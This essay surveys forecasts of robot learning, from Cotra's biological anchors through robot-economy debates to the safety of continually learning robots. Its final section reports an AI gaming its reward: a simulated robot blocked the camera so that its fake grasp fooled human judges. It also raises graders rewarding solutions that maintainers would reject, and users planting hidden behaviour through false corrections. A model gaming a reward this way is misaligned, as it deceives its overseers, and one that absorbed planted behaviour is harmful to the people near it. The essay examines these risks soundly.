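Nobody has yet run such a test, so forecasters who use a human lifetime as a yardstick have instead estimated how much computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is easier. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when a company might be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, or TAI. The research organisation Epoch AI describes this as a model whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation training would take, because the brain shows that general intelligence is possible.

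### From a childhood to 10²⁴ operations

The lifetime anchor takes the computation of a human brain growing up as the amount needed to train a comparable AI. The raw figure is a single multiplication:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each handles a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 2×10¹⁵ signals a second, so Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second fits that range if each signal counts as about one operation. A billion seconds is about 32 years, her rough estimate of how long a person takes to reach peak productivity.

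The choice of lifetime hardly matters, because Cotra's later adjustments are far larger than the differences it makes. Her 32 years include sleep. The 467,000 waking hours of an 80-year life would give 1.7×10²⁴ operations, and an 18-year childhood, including sleep, would give 6×10²³.

Cotra didn't expect engineers to match the brain's efficiency, so she multiplied the raw figure by about 1,000. She calls the number somewhat arbitrary but gives several reasons for a large increase, one being that machines already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and a person reading without a break would need about 100 of these 32-year lifetimes to get through them. (Frank's figure of 500 billion is the size of the collection, which GPT-3 didn't use in full.) DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's program for the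 game Dota had 200.

Another reason is that a larger model needs more operations for each second of experience, and it also needs more seconds of experience because it has more parameters to adjust. Cotra estimates that training a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation.

Cotra also drew on a brief comparison of technology with nature by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers. Human-made devices typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thought a lifetime of learning was more like making a brain than running one. Finally, babies may start with some grasp of faces, objects and language, and a machine would need extra computation to catch up.

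The adjustment gave a median of 10²⁷ operations, with a very wide spread. Cotra then ruled out anything below the 10²³ operations that AlphaStar had used, and gave less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative model already. These changes removed about 30 percent of the anchor's probability and moved the median to 10²⁸, or 10,000 times the raw figure.

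### Why evolution gives a much larger number

The evolution anchor counts the operations performed by every animal brain since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second and 10⁴¹ over the whole period, which is 10¹⁷ times the raw lifetime figure.

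Cotra used six anchors in all, and gave some probability to the possibility that every one of them was too low.

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
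| More than any of these | None given | 10% |

The horizon is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. It matters because the computation needed for training is roughly the model's operations per second, times the horizon in seconds, times the number of attempts. Cotra lists repetitive factory handwork, such as tying knots, gluing and folding, among the jobs that might need only short horizons. A grasp succeeds or fails within seconds, while assembling a box can take ten minutes. Learning to run a household well could involve much longer horizons, since nobody may notice for months that a winter coat was stored badly.

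Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work for general readers, considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than natural selection. AlphaStar's training is good evidence for this. By Cotra's estimate, it used less computation than animal brains perform in one second. If machines learned no more efficiently than evolution, the program should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra similarly points out that machines had learned a good deal about recognising objects and controlling movement, both skills that robots need, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used.

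To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Her median date was about 2050. The lifetime anchor had little influence on that date because it received only 5 percent of the weight.

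### What later training runs show

Companies have since trained models with far more computation than the raw lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's language model PaLM (2022) took 2.5×10²⁴ operations, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) about 2×10²⁵, and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) about 5×10²⁶.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with the raw figure (10²⁴) | Compared with Cotra's final median (10²⁸) |
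|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 10²³ | 0.1 times | 0.001% |
| PaLM | 2.5×10²⁴ | 2.5 times | 0.025% |
| GPT-4 | 2×10²⁵ | 20 times | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 500 times | 5% |

A lifetime's worth of computation clearly isn't enough to produce a machine that learns as efficiently as a person. Five hundred lifetimes' worth wasn't enough either, since a model like Grok 4 still needs far more text than anyone could read.

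The estimate of the brain's computing speed could be too low. For a 32-year lifetime to equal Grok 4's training, the brain would have to perform 5×10¹⁷ operations a second, and each signal at a synapse would have to count as at least 250 operations. That may be possible if much of the brain's computation happens inside its cells. But a higher estimate would explain only the difference in computation, not why a seven-year-old can do far more than GEN-1 after far fewer hours of experience.

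The results fit Cotra's adjusted figures better. Training Grok 4 took half the computation of her first median and a twentieth of her final one. Her figures also assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled every 2.5 years since then, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 2×10²⁷ operations with those algorithms. On her trends for efficiency, prices and spending, the largest training runs would reach the equivalent of 10²⁸ operations around 2027. If they pass that level without producing transformative AI, the lifetime anchor will look weaker, but it will still be hard to disprove because half of its probability lies on larger amounts of computation.

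Counting operations also ignores what they are spent on, which is a more basic problem for robots. Grok 4 was trained on very different material from what a child sees and touches, so even an exact match in the number of operations wouldn't mean that it had learned to wring out a cloth. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's method treats computing power as the main obstacle, although giving an AI enough attempts at the right tasks may prove harder. This concern applies especially to physical skills. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) predicts that the speed of progress will depend on good training data and on combining large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world, and it doesn't list computation as a separate limit.

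Cotra points out that a model learning over very long horizons would have to run thousands of steps a second, or training would take too long. A simulated robot can do that if the simulator is fast enough, but a real robot has to wait for physical processes, such as water boiling, to happen at their normal speed.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs barely helps in estimating how much the other needs. His analogy was that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could first draw that much power.

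Yudkowsky also thought that AGI would come from methods nobody had invented yet. A new method can suddenly change the amount of computation required, and forecasts that assume efficiency doubles steadily every few years don't account for that. He also pointed to earlier forecasts that had failed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to project human-level AI for around 2010.

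Cotra anticipated part of this, saying that her estimates apply to the algorithms of 2020 and that future ones may need less computation. Epoch AI reports her view that the model probably gives dates that are too late in the long run, since researchers are likely to find other routes. Karnofsky answers sceptics by using the anchors to put bounds on the date rather than to pinpoint it. If training a huge model by brute force would eventually work, the year someone can afford to do so is a rough upper limit, because a better method can only make the date earlier.

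This is a reasonable defence of the larger anchors if brute force would work at all. Some critics think current methods can't reproduce human reasoning at any scale. Karnofsky isn't persuaded, and Cotra allows for some of this risk by assigning a 10 percent probability to "more than any of these".

The lifetime anchor is still a poor guide to timing. Labs passed 10²⁴ operations with PaLM, and human-like learning did not suddenly arrive. Yudkowsky was right that this number had no special significance for the methods of the day. Multiplying it by 1,000 or 10,000 gives a more plausible forecast, but that forecast depends mostly on the multiplier, which comes more from judgement about machines than from knowledge of brains.

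### Could a brain-like algorithm change everything at once?

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who imagined the learner driver with 18 years of virtual experience, argues by contrast that an algorithm as efficient as the brain's must exist, because a person learns from one lifetime of experience. In his view, today's language models use a different, much less efficient algorithm. If researchers discovered one closer to the brain's, they might need only a small part of the data and computation that companies now use.

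Progress could then be abrupt. An early version of the new algorithm might look unimpressive beside the best language models, so few people would notice it. But once researchers got it working, they wouldn't have to wait years for bigger data centres. If a company took 100 days to perform Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ operations, the same machines could perform the brain's 10²⁴ in under five hours.

Experience would be harder to speed up. To fit 32 years into those five hours, a virtual world would have to run about 58,000 times as fast as the real one. The learner would also have to overcome the reality gap when it moved into a robot. A physical robot with the algorithm of a human brain might still need years to learn as much as an adult, although engineers could then copy what it had learned into other robots.

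Cotra doubts that such a jump is close. She saw no plausible way to improve sample efficiency dramatically within two to five years. If a cheap way existed, she argues, AI companies would be badly undervalued, and their models would go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy each year to adding hundreds of trillions, with little in between. Technology rarely develops like that. Her argument works well against a method that companies could already use, but less well against Byrnes's, because investors can't value an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

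The algorithm might also be difficult to find, although the genome's small size could mean that the brain's learning rules are fairly simple. Cotra thinks that to design something as compact as the genome, researchers would have to learn how it builds a brain or find an equally good design without that knowledge. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine the genome's instructions, and a copy with a few details missing might learn badly.

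Current methods may make a brain-like algorithm less necessary. After a vast amount of pretraining, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people on most levels of unfamiliar puzzle games. Machines can therefore learn quickly in some areas without learning as a child does. It is uncertain whether the same approach would make robots learn quickly, because far less data exists on physical skills. If it does, their learning speed would probably improve gradually as companies gather more data.

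Even a sudden advance in learning would spread slowly to physical work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that software spreads almost instantly, while factories have to build every robot from physical components. Existing robots' hardware might also be inadequate. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant leans towards thinking that robots, like self-driving cars, are limited more by their software than by their hardware, but accepts that robot hands may lack the necessary dexterity and sense of touch. If they do, they would limit robots running Byrnes's algorithm from the first day.

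### Current forecasts for robots

Forecasts about robots mostly concern what they will be able to do and what they will cost. Many come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate dates and probabilities. In July 2026, 112 of its forecasters gave a 74 percent chance, up from 45 percent the previous November, that a "commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" would cost less than $20,000 before 2030.

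That is a large change in eight months, but a robot with modest abilities could meet the question's criteria. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, and forecasters cite uncertainty about how Metaculus will judge the outcome as one reason for a higher probability. GEN-1.5 could already copy some simple tasks from a single short demonstration. A cheap robot that learned to tidy toys the same way might count, even if it needed a person's help with most other chores.

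As of November 2025, the median answer from 53 forecasters on Metaculus to "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" was August 2032. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038. The table compares this question with others from the same page and from Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a list by one user.

| What robots would do | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median date |
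|---|---|---|---|
| Match a kindergartner at building with LEGO | November 2025 | 219 | March 2027 |
| Build IKEA furniture on their own | October 2026 | 32 | November 2029 |
| Build a personal computer on their own | October 2026 | 23 | February 2030 |
| Build a small house on their own | October 2026 | 16 | August 2032 |
| Work reliably as general household robots | November 2025 | 53 | August 2032 |
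| Change a baby's diaper safely and unassisted | November 2025 | 18 | July 2041 |

These dates come from small and probably different groups, so they don't fit together well. It seems odd that robots would build a house in the same month that a general household robot arrives, or that such a robot would be on sale for nine years before one that can change a diaper. Part of the nine-year gap may come from the wording, since the diaper question requires a product that works safely on an infant. The forecasts can also be out of date. In November 2025, the middle half of the LEGO forecast still began in April 2025, which suggests that some people hadn't revised their answers.

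Some forecasts have moved closer. An earlier copy of the computer-building question, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, had a median of August 2030 from 19 forecasters, six months later than the median as of October 2026. With so few forecasters, a handful of new answers could account for the change.

Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" also involves robots. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, and the median forecast for this question was April 2033, from about 1,800 forecasters in February 2026. One successful demonstration of the assembly is enough. The system must also pass a demanding Turing test and do well on written exams, so the date isn't a forecast of robot skill alone.

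Experts have given later dates for general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey in which most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The institute has also polled this panel about robotics. In a survey by the engineering organisation IEEE, covered by The Robot Report, 52 percent of technology leaders expected robotics to be among the industries that AI would affect most in 2026, and 77 percent agreed that humanoid robots would eventually seem like ordinary co-workers. Those answers show enthusiasm but don't include a date for any particular skill.

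People who build humanoids can be more cautious. Fortune (2025) found that many attendees at an industry conference doubted that truly humanlike robots would arrive soon. Cosima du Pasquier, who runs Haptica Robotics, said the field had "a very, very big hill to climb". Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) nevertheless expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. Only 23 people had answered by late 2025, and the robots sold could still rely heavily on remote operators.

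### Questions that would measure learning speed

Metaculus has a series of ten robotics questions written with Epoch AI, but none compares a robot's learning speed with a human lifetime. They cover finished skills, company valuations, production and deployment. The LEGO question comes closest because it compares a machine with a child, but a robot could match the child after a thousand years of simulated practice and still count as a success.

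A useful forecasting question has to specify skills as well as hours of experience. GEN-1's training data already exceeds a waking lifetime (467,000 hours), but that total doesn't show how well it learns. If a robot had to learn 10,000 everyday skills within a waking lifetime of experience, it could spend an average of about 47 hours on each, including that skill's share of pretraining.

Forecasters could estimate the year in which a robot will first need no more practice than the median adult on the proposed test of 40 unfamiliar tasks. They could also forecast how many hours a robot will need to reach a 95 percent success rate on a new task, how far that number will fall by the fortieth task, and how many earlier skills the robot will keep.

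Transfer to new objects and places may be the most informative of these measures. In a 2026 assessment of robot capabilities, Epoch AI calls it the main bottleneck, because developers usually demonstrate robots on tasks and in settings they have fine-tuned them for. Forecasters could estimate when a robot trained in ten homes will succeed at 90 percent of the same chores in a hundred other homes without further practice.

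As with the towel-folding robot, working speed is a poor substitute for these measures. According to Epoch AI, robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they can work longer hours. A robot that takes three times as long and works 20 hours a day does about five-sixths as much as a person does in eight hours, however long the robot took to learn the job.

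## Economic effects if what one machine learns serves all

A robot that learns slowly can still be worth buying if another robot has already learned its job. An employer has to train each new worker, but a control policy that works in one warehouse can run in a thousand others the same day if the robots and the work are similar enough.

### One learner in every job

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Levine, thinks copying of this kind could transform the economy. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that language models are less useful than their test scores suggest because they don't improve on the job. He compared working with one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. The models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment without losing earlier skills.

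With that ability, copies of one model could work as accountants, editors and engineers, learn each job as a person would, and combine what they had learned, so the model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could lead to superintelligence quite quickly, even if algorithms stopped improving.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar learner when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He imagines a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little and learns programming or medicine by trial and error. Asked about merging copies, Sutskever said very rapid economic growth was possible but its pace was hard to predict, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also expects today's methods to "go some distance and then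 peter out", so on his view the argument still depends on finding at least one new algorithm to produce the learner.

### What the argument needs

Patel's argument requires machines that learn a job about as efficiently as people do, and a way to merge the machines' experience without losing much of it. Employers also have to use the machines in many kinds of jobs and let the developer reuse what the machines learn.

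Estimates of when machines will learn that efficiently vary widely. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. A writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, assuming AI would speed up AI research. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected early versions of this ability soon but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

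In a comment on the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the question of how much computation such learning would need. Like Byrnes, he thinks companies already have enough computers for a machine that learns as efficiently as a person and uses no more computation than a brain. He expects that such a machine would be vastly superhuman almost at once. But efficient learning might take far more computation per lesson, which would make merging the lessons of millions of copies slow and expensive.

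Patel considers robotics mainly a problem of algorithms, because people can do useful work with today's robots after very little practice at operating them. Evidence from AgiBot's robots partly supports his view. Their operators succeeded in most attempts, but the researchers had chosen tasks that suited the robots. Nobody has shown that a skilled operator could do a plumber's work with the same grippers.

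One problem with merging is that much job knowledge is local. Patel recalls a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn to do this. Patel objects that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. A merged model would also have to keep track of where each lesson applies. If one robot learns that a family keeps its knives in the top drawer, the model shouldn't apply that to every kitchen.

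The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents could bring what they learn back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. New copies would then start with the common skills, which would be a large head start, but each would still need some time to learn the local skills at every new workplace.

Later copies also have less to discover. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less. Suppose a problem comes up for one consultant in a thousand each year. A thousand independent copies have a 63 percent chance of encountering it at least once in a year, and a million copies are almost certain to. The extra copies mostly add experience of one-in-a-million problems, which hardly matter in consulting but could matter a great deal for a robot that lifts patients out of bed.

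### Learning that has to wait for the world

Machines need to be at work already to get experience. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs AI companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it, a little like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency can't help when there is no relevant experience to learn from. He doubts that simulation can supply that experience, because what customers want becomes clear only when they choose. He also notes that on SWE-bench, a coding test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A machine that practised only against such tests could steadily improve its scores without becoming more useful.

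Reed concludes that broad competence will come from slow, costly deployment. He disputes the speed of Patel's explosion more than the idea, since both expect the learning to happen on the job. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games, which came after Reed's essay, suggests that general training helps with unpractised tasks more than he allows. But those games respond to every move at once, while the results of physical work often take longer to appear. Ten thousand roofing robots could repair ten thousand roofs in a day but would have to wait until winter to find out which repairs leaked.

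Customers may also refuse to share what the robots learn. A carmaker has little reason to let its assembly methods improve the robots in a rival's plant. If refusals or competition split the experience among several developers, each model would still improve, but more slowly. Suppose errors fall with experience according to a power law with an exponent of 0.3, a moderate value chosen for illustration. Five models, each trained on a fifth of the experience, would then each make about 62 percent more errors than one model trained on all of it.

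### The price of a trained worker

An example with hypothetical round numbers shows how copying changes the cost of training. In the example, a person takes four years to learn a trade, and teaching, materials and spoiled work cost the employer $80,000 over that time. A robot policy for the same trade costs $50 million to develop and test, plus $5,000 to adapt it to each robot and workplace.

training cost per robot = development cost ÷ number of robots + cost of adapting each one

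| | 100 workers | 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Training a person | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| One robot's share of development | $500,000 | $500 |
| Adapting one robot | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total per robot | $505,000 | $5,500 |

With 100 robots, the policy costs over six times as much per worker as training people. The two break even at about 670 robots, and with 100,000 the policy costs less than a tenth as much. At that size, nearly all of the cost is adaptation, so enlarging the fleet further saves almost nothing. If every workplace needed $80,000 of engineering, the policy would not be cheaper at any fleet size. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the local knowledge that Patel describes.

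The example assumes that one robot replaces one worker. If a robot takes ten times as long as a person but works 20 hours a day, it does a quarter of an eight-hour worker's job. In the larger fleet, the policy would then cost $22,000 per worker replaced, still well below $80,000.

Training is a small part of what a worker costs, though. Spread over a 40-year career, $80,000 of training comes to $2,000 a year, while a year's wages come to $60,000 (2,000 hours at $30 an hour). Copying a learned skill matters more for how fast a business can grow than for its labor costs. An employer who needs 100,000 more tradespeople has to wait four years for them to train, but once a robot policy for the trade exists, the employer only has to wait for the robots themselves.

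Robot prices are already low enough to make replacing human labor attractive. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Unitree's G1, a child-sized humanoid, costs about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell the larger Optimus for $20,000. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it matched a worker who costs $30 an hour. Binder assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At the same price and wage, a robot that took three times as long and worked 20 hours a day would need five months, and one that took ten times as long would need 16 months. These estimates exclude spending on electricity, repairs and supervision.

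### Factories set the pace

However fast robots learn, manufacturers still have to build them. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, fewer than the 19,500 robots needed to record a waking lifetime of experience in a day. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

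If robots suddenly became capable of most manual jobs, the first shortage would probably be of precision reducers, the gears that sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for force. The typical humanoid Epoch AI describes has six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Cameras and batteries wouldn't be an obstacle because factories already make them in huge quantities.

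Building new factories also takes time, about 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take under a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Epoch AI thinks that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

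Even building 10 million humanoids a year would be slow compared with copying software. At that rate, building one for each of a billion workers would take a century. If each robot lasted five years, the fleet would never exceed 50 million, because all new robots would then go to replacing old ones. A learned skill may therefore spread first through simpler machines without legs, such as robotic arms bolted to workbenches. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year.

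Power is a slower constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, allows about one kilowatt per robot, so 50 million robots running at once would draw 50 gigawatts, the output of around 50 large nuclear reactors. Even in an investment boom, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double.

### Robots that build robots

Production could speed up greatly once robots build factories, gears and other robots. Epoch AI mostly leaves this possibility out of its estimates. The research organisation Forethought examines it in *The Industrial Explosion*, which assumes plenty of AI systems that can think as well as top human experts.

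One of Forethought's methods estimates how quickly robots could double their numbers by comparing the value that factories and equipment produce with what they cost to build. Without adjustment, it gives a doubling time of about five months. That would require builders to finish in weeks a factory that now takes one or two years, and equipment to pay for itself in months instead of about a decade. Allowing for these constraints gives a doubling time of one to two years, which cheap AI labour might cut to about a year. Forethought's overall conclusion is more cautious, with first doublings taking a few years.

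Forethought's estimates for later growth are much less reliable, because they vary too widely to show much about how fast growth would become. Robots running on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could number 100 trillion, a billion times as many humanoids as anyone had built when Forethought wrote. Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If that pattern held over a billionfold increase, the doubling time would fall to a few days on conservative assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on aggressive ones.

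Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with 2017 production methods. Its physical output would double about once a year. The technical series finds that if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the doubling time would still be only just over two years with factory capacity used at today's rate. This is because robots and computing make up a small part of what the economy would have to build. The rest is mainly machinery, metal, construction and energy.

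Both analyses depend on how much output goes back into production. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors acknowledged that the estimate assumes 100 percent reinvestment. The economy now reinvests about 20 percent, and at that rate, the author wrote, doublings would take five times as long. A simplified formula suggests that the delay could be even greater:

growth rate = share reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment − share of equipment that wears out

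Suppose a dollar of equipment produces 80 cents of output a year and 6 percent of the equipment wears out annually. If the economy reinvests all its output, it doubles in 11 months. Doubling takes two years if it reinvests half, and about seven if it reinvests a fifth, because repairs and replacements use up much of the smaller investment. Binder replies that countries invest so little today because they would have no workers for additional factories. Robot workers would remove that reason, though voters and owners might still prefer to consume more of what the machines make.

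Critics also point to raw materials, since a new mine typically needs over a decade of exploration and studies, then about four years of planning and construction. Defenders answer that a long delay need not mean slow growth. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, each new wave of mines has to be eight times as large as the last. That is possible in principle, but investors would have to pay for those mines three years before the robots that need them existed. One reader of Binder's series expects advanced computer chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder doubts it because chip factories are a small share of the equipment required, but he says he hasn't looked at them in detail.

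Many economists expect far less growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide production into tasks and find that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by moving work from people to machines that improve faster. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary of their findings by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). But the tasks that resist automation become "weak links". If a robot does nine of a job's ten equally long steps instantly, the remaining step still limits the job to ten times its original speed. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of these weak-link tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports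 that Jones and Tonetti's projections put output only 4 percent higher by 2040.

Binder thinks weak links matter less than this, since the people freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That would require them to be able to do the remaining work and to live near it. The larger disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Binder assumes it will, though he acknowledges in his technical series that forecasters of slow growth may be right to expect otherwise. A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since robots that need a separate policy for each packaging or assembly task leave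 many weak links.

### Work for people

Human workers could at first become more valuable while robots are scarce. Forethought expects AI to direct people before it replaces them, telling each worker what to do next and helping firms run better. It thinks this might raise output severalfold and could push up wages for physical work. Binder similarly expects that a rush to build automated factories will temporarily draw more people into factory work.

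Making robots would create few jobs compared with the number of workers whose work the robots could do. By Epoch AI's estimates, plants that turn out 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, plus about 40,000 to build the plants. Even if each robot did only a quarter of a worker's job, a year's production would do the work of 2.5 million people. Suppliers and repair shops would also add jobs, but they would have to add many times as many as the plants to make up the difference.

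The training example suggests that workers whose tasks vary least would be affected first. A policy copied across thousands of identical phone-packaging benches needs little adaptation, so it quickly becomes cheap. Repairing old houses requires much more adaptation because each one has different pipes, walls and faulty earlier repairs. Even in varied trades, apprentices may be exposed earlier than experienced workers, since they usually start with the routine tasks. If employers stop hiring apprentices, those trades could run short of experienced workers while robots still can't replace them.

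### Who owns the fleet

The high cost of developing a policy and the low cost of copying it favour large firms. In the example, a company with 100,000 robots pays $5,500 to train each one, and a newcomer with 1,000 pays $55,000. The larger company also gathers more experience, but that advantage shrinks as the fleet grows, as it did for AgiBot's robots. Patel doubts that the first company to develop continual learning would dominate the market. Previous advantages, such as having more users, have done little to reduce competition between AI developers, because rivals soon learned to copy each advance. Sutskever also expects several very capable AIs to appear at about the same time.

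The market for four-legged robots fits this more hopeful view so far. Unitree leads it with about 40 percent of world sales, yet Chinese manufacturers have cut prices to more than 90 percent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. This evidence is about hardware, however, and a customer can replace a robot dog more easily than a system that has spent five years learning how a particular hospital works.

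Reed expects owners of scarce data to have more bargaining power than they realise. A group of hospitals could charge a developer for access, or insist on keeping what the robots learn there. He also suggests that AI companies might respond by entering whole industries themselves, because a company that runs its own warehouses doesn't need a customer's permission to learn from them. Competition between developers would then do little to help the warehouse firms they displaced.

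Binder worries more about governments. Rulers have depended on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that full automation could make every state resemble an oil state whose government can ignore its people. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building up industry even after losing the race to develop AI. How quickly such a lead would grow depends on the disputed growth rates. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year, but only about 1.6 times if it doubles every three years.

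## Safety and regulation of robots that keep learning

Copying a learned skill to other robots saves training time, but it also spreads the skill's faults. Robots that share one policy can pick up the same dangerous habit in thousands of places overnight, whereas a person with such a habit endangers those nearby. Even a single robot becomes more hazardous when it learns on the job, because it makes mistakes as it tries new actions.

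### How learning can cause harm

A robot learning how firmly to hold a glass must sometimes hold it too firmly or too loosely. In a laboratory, this breaks a glass, but in a home it could also spill hot tea on a child. Practising in simulation avoids many such accidents, but Billard and colleagues expect robots to need some real exploration throughout their working lives, because their surroundings and bodies change. After five or eight years, a robot may have a different gripper or motor, and engineers lack good methods for automatically transferring its skills to even a slightly altered machine.

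A reward covers only what engineers have thought to measure, and a robot can earn it in ways they didn't intend. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged short videos of a simulated robot learning to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, so the judges approved. The laundry robot of Amin and colleagues scores better by moving faster, and nearly hitting a bystander's face doesn't lower its score unless the person labelling the attempt counts the near miss as a failure.

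Later learning can also make a robot less cautious. Suppose a robot has learned to slow down near people and then spends a month practising in an empty warehouse. Slowing down brings no reward there, so training may gradually remove the habit. Methods that prevent forgetting only partly solve this problem. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led by Coursey found, in simulated tests with changing conditions, that less forgetting did not reliably keep behaviour safe. One reason may be that the safe action can change. For example, a robot that perfectly remembers its stopping distance on a dry floor will still misjudge the distance it needs on a wet one.

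When robots share a policy, a faulty update can reach all of them before anyone notices, as has happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a defective update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate the update had already crashed 8.5 million computers. If 19,500 robots received an update that made each of them cause an average of one injury per 100 hours of work, they would cause about 195 injuries in the first hour.

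Some faults could be deliberate. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting hidden behaviour in a model that merges what it learns from everyone. A robot fleet that trains on its operators' corrections has the same weakness, since one operator could repeatedly give false corrections that teach a robot to ignore a warning light.

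### Learning under a limit on harm

Researchers usually describe safe learning as a search for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping expected harm within a budget. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the standard formula:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over many attempts, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The cost, cₜ, is a number that engineers assign to harm, such as 1 for each collision. γ is again the discount on later events, and d is the budget.

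When harm is measured separately from reward, a robot can't make up for a collision by finishing sooner. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, this works only if the measure of harm captures the real danger. If only collisions count, a robot can spill hot tea without getting any closer to its limit on harm.

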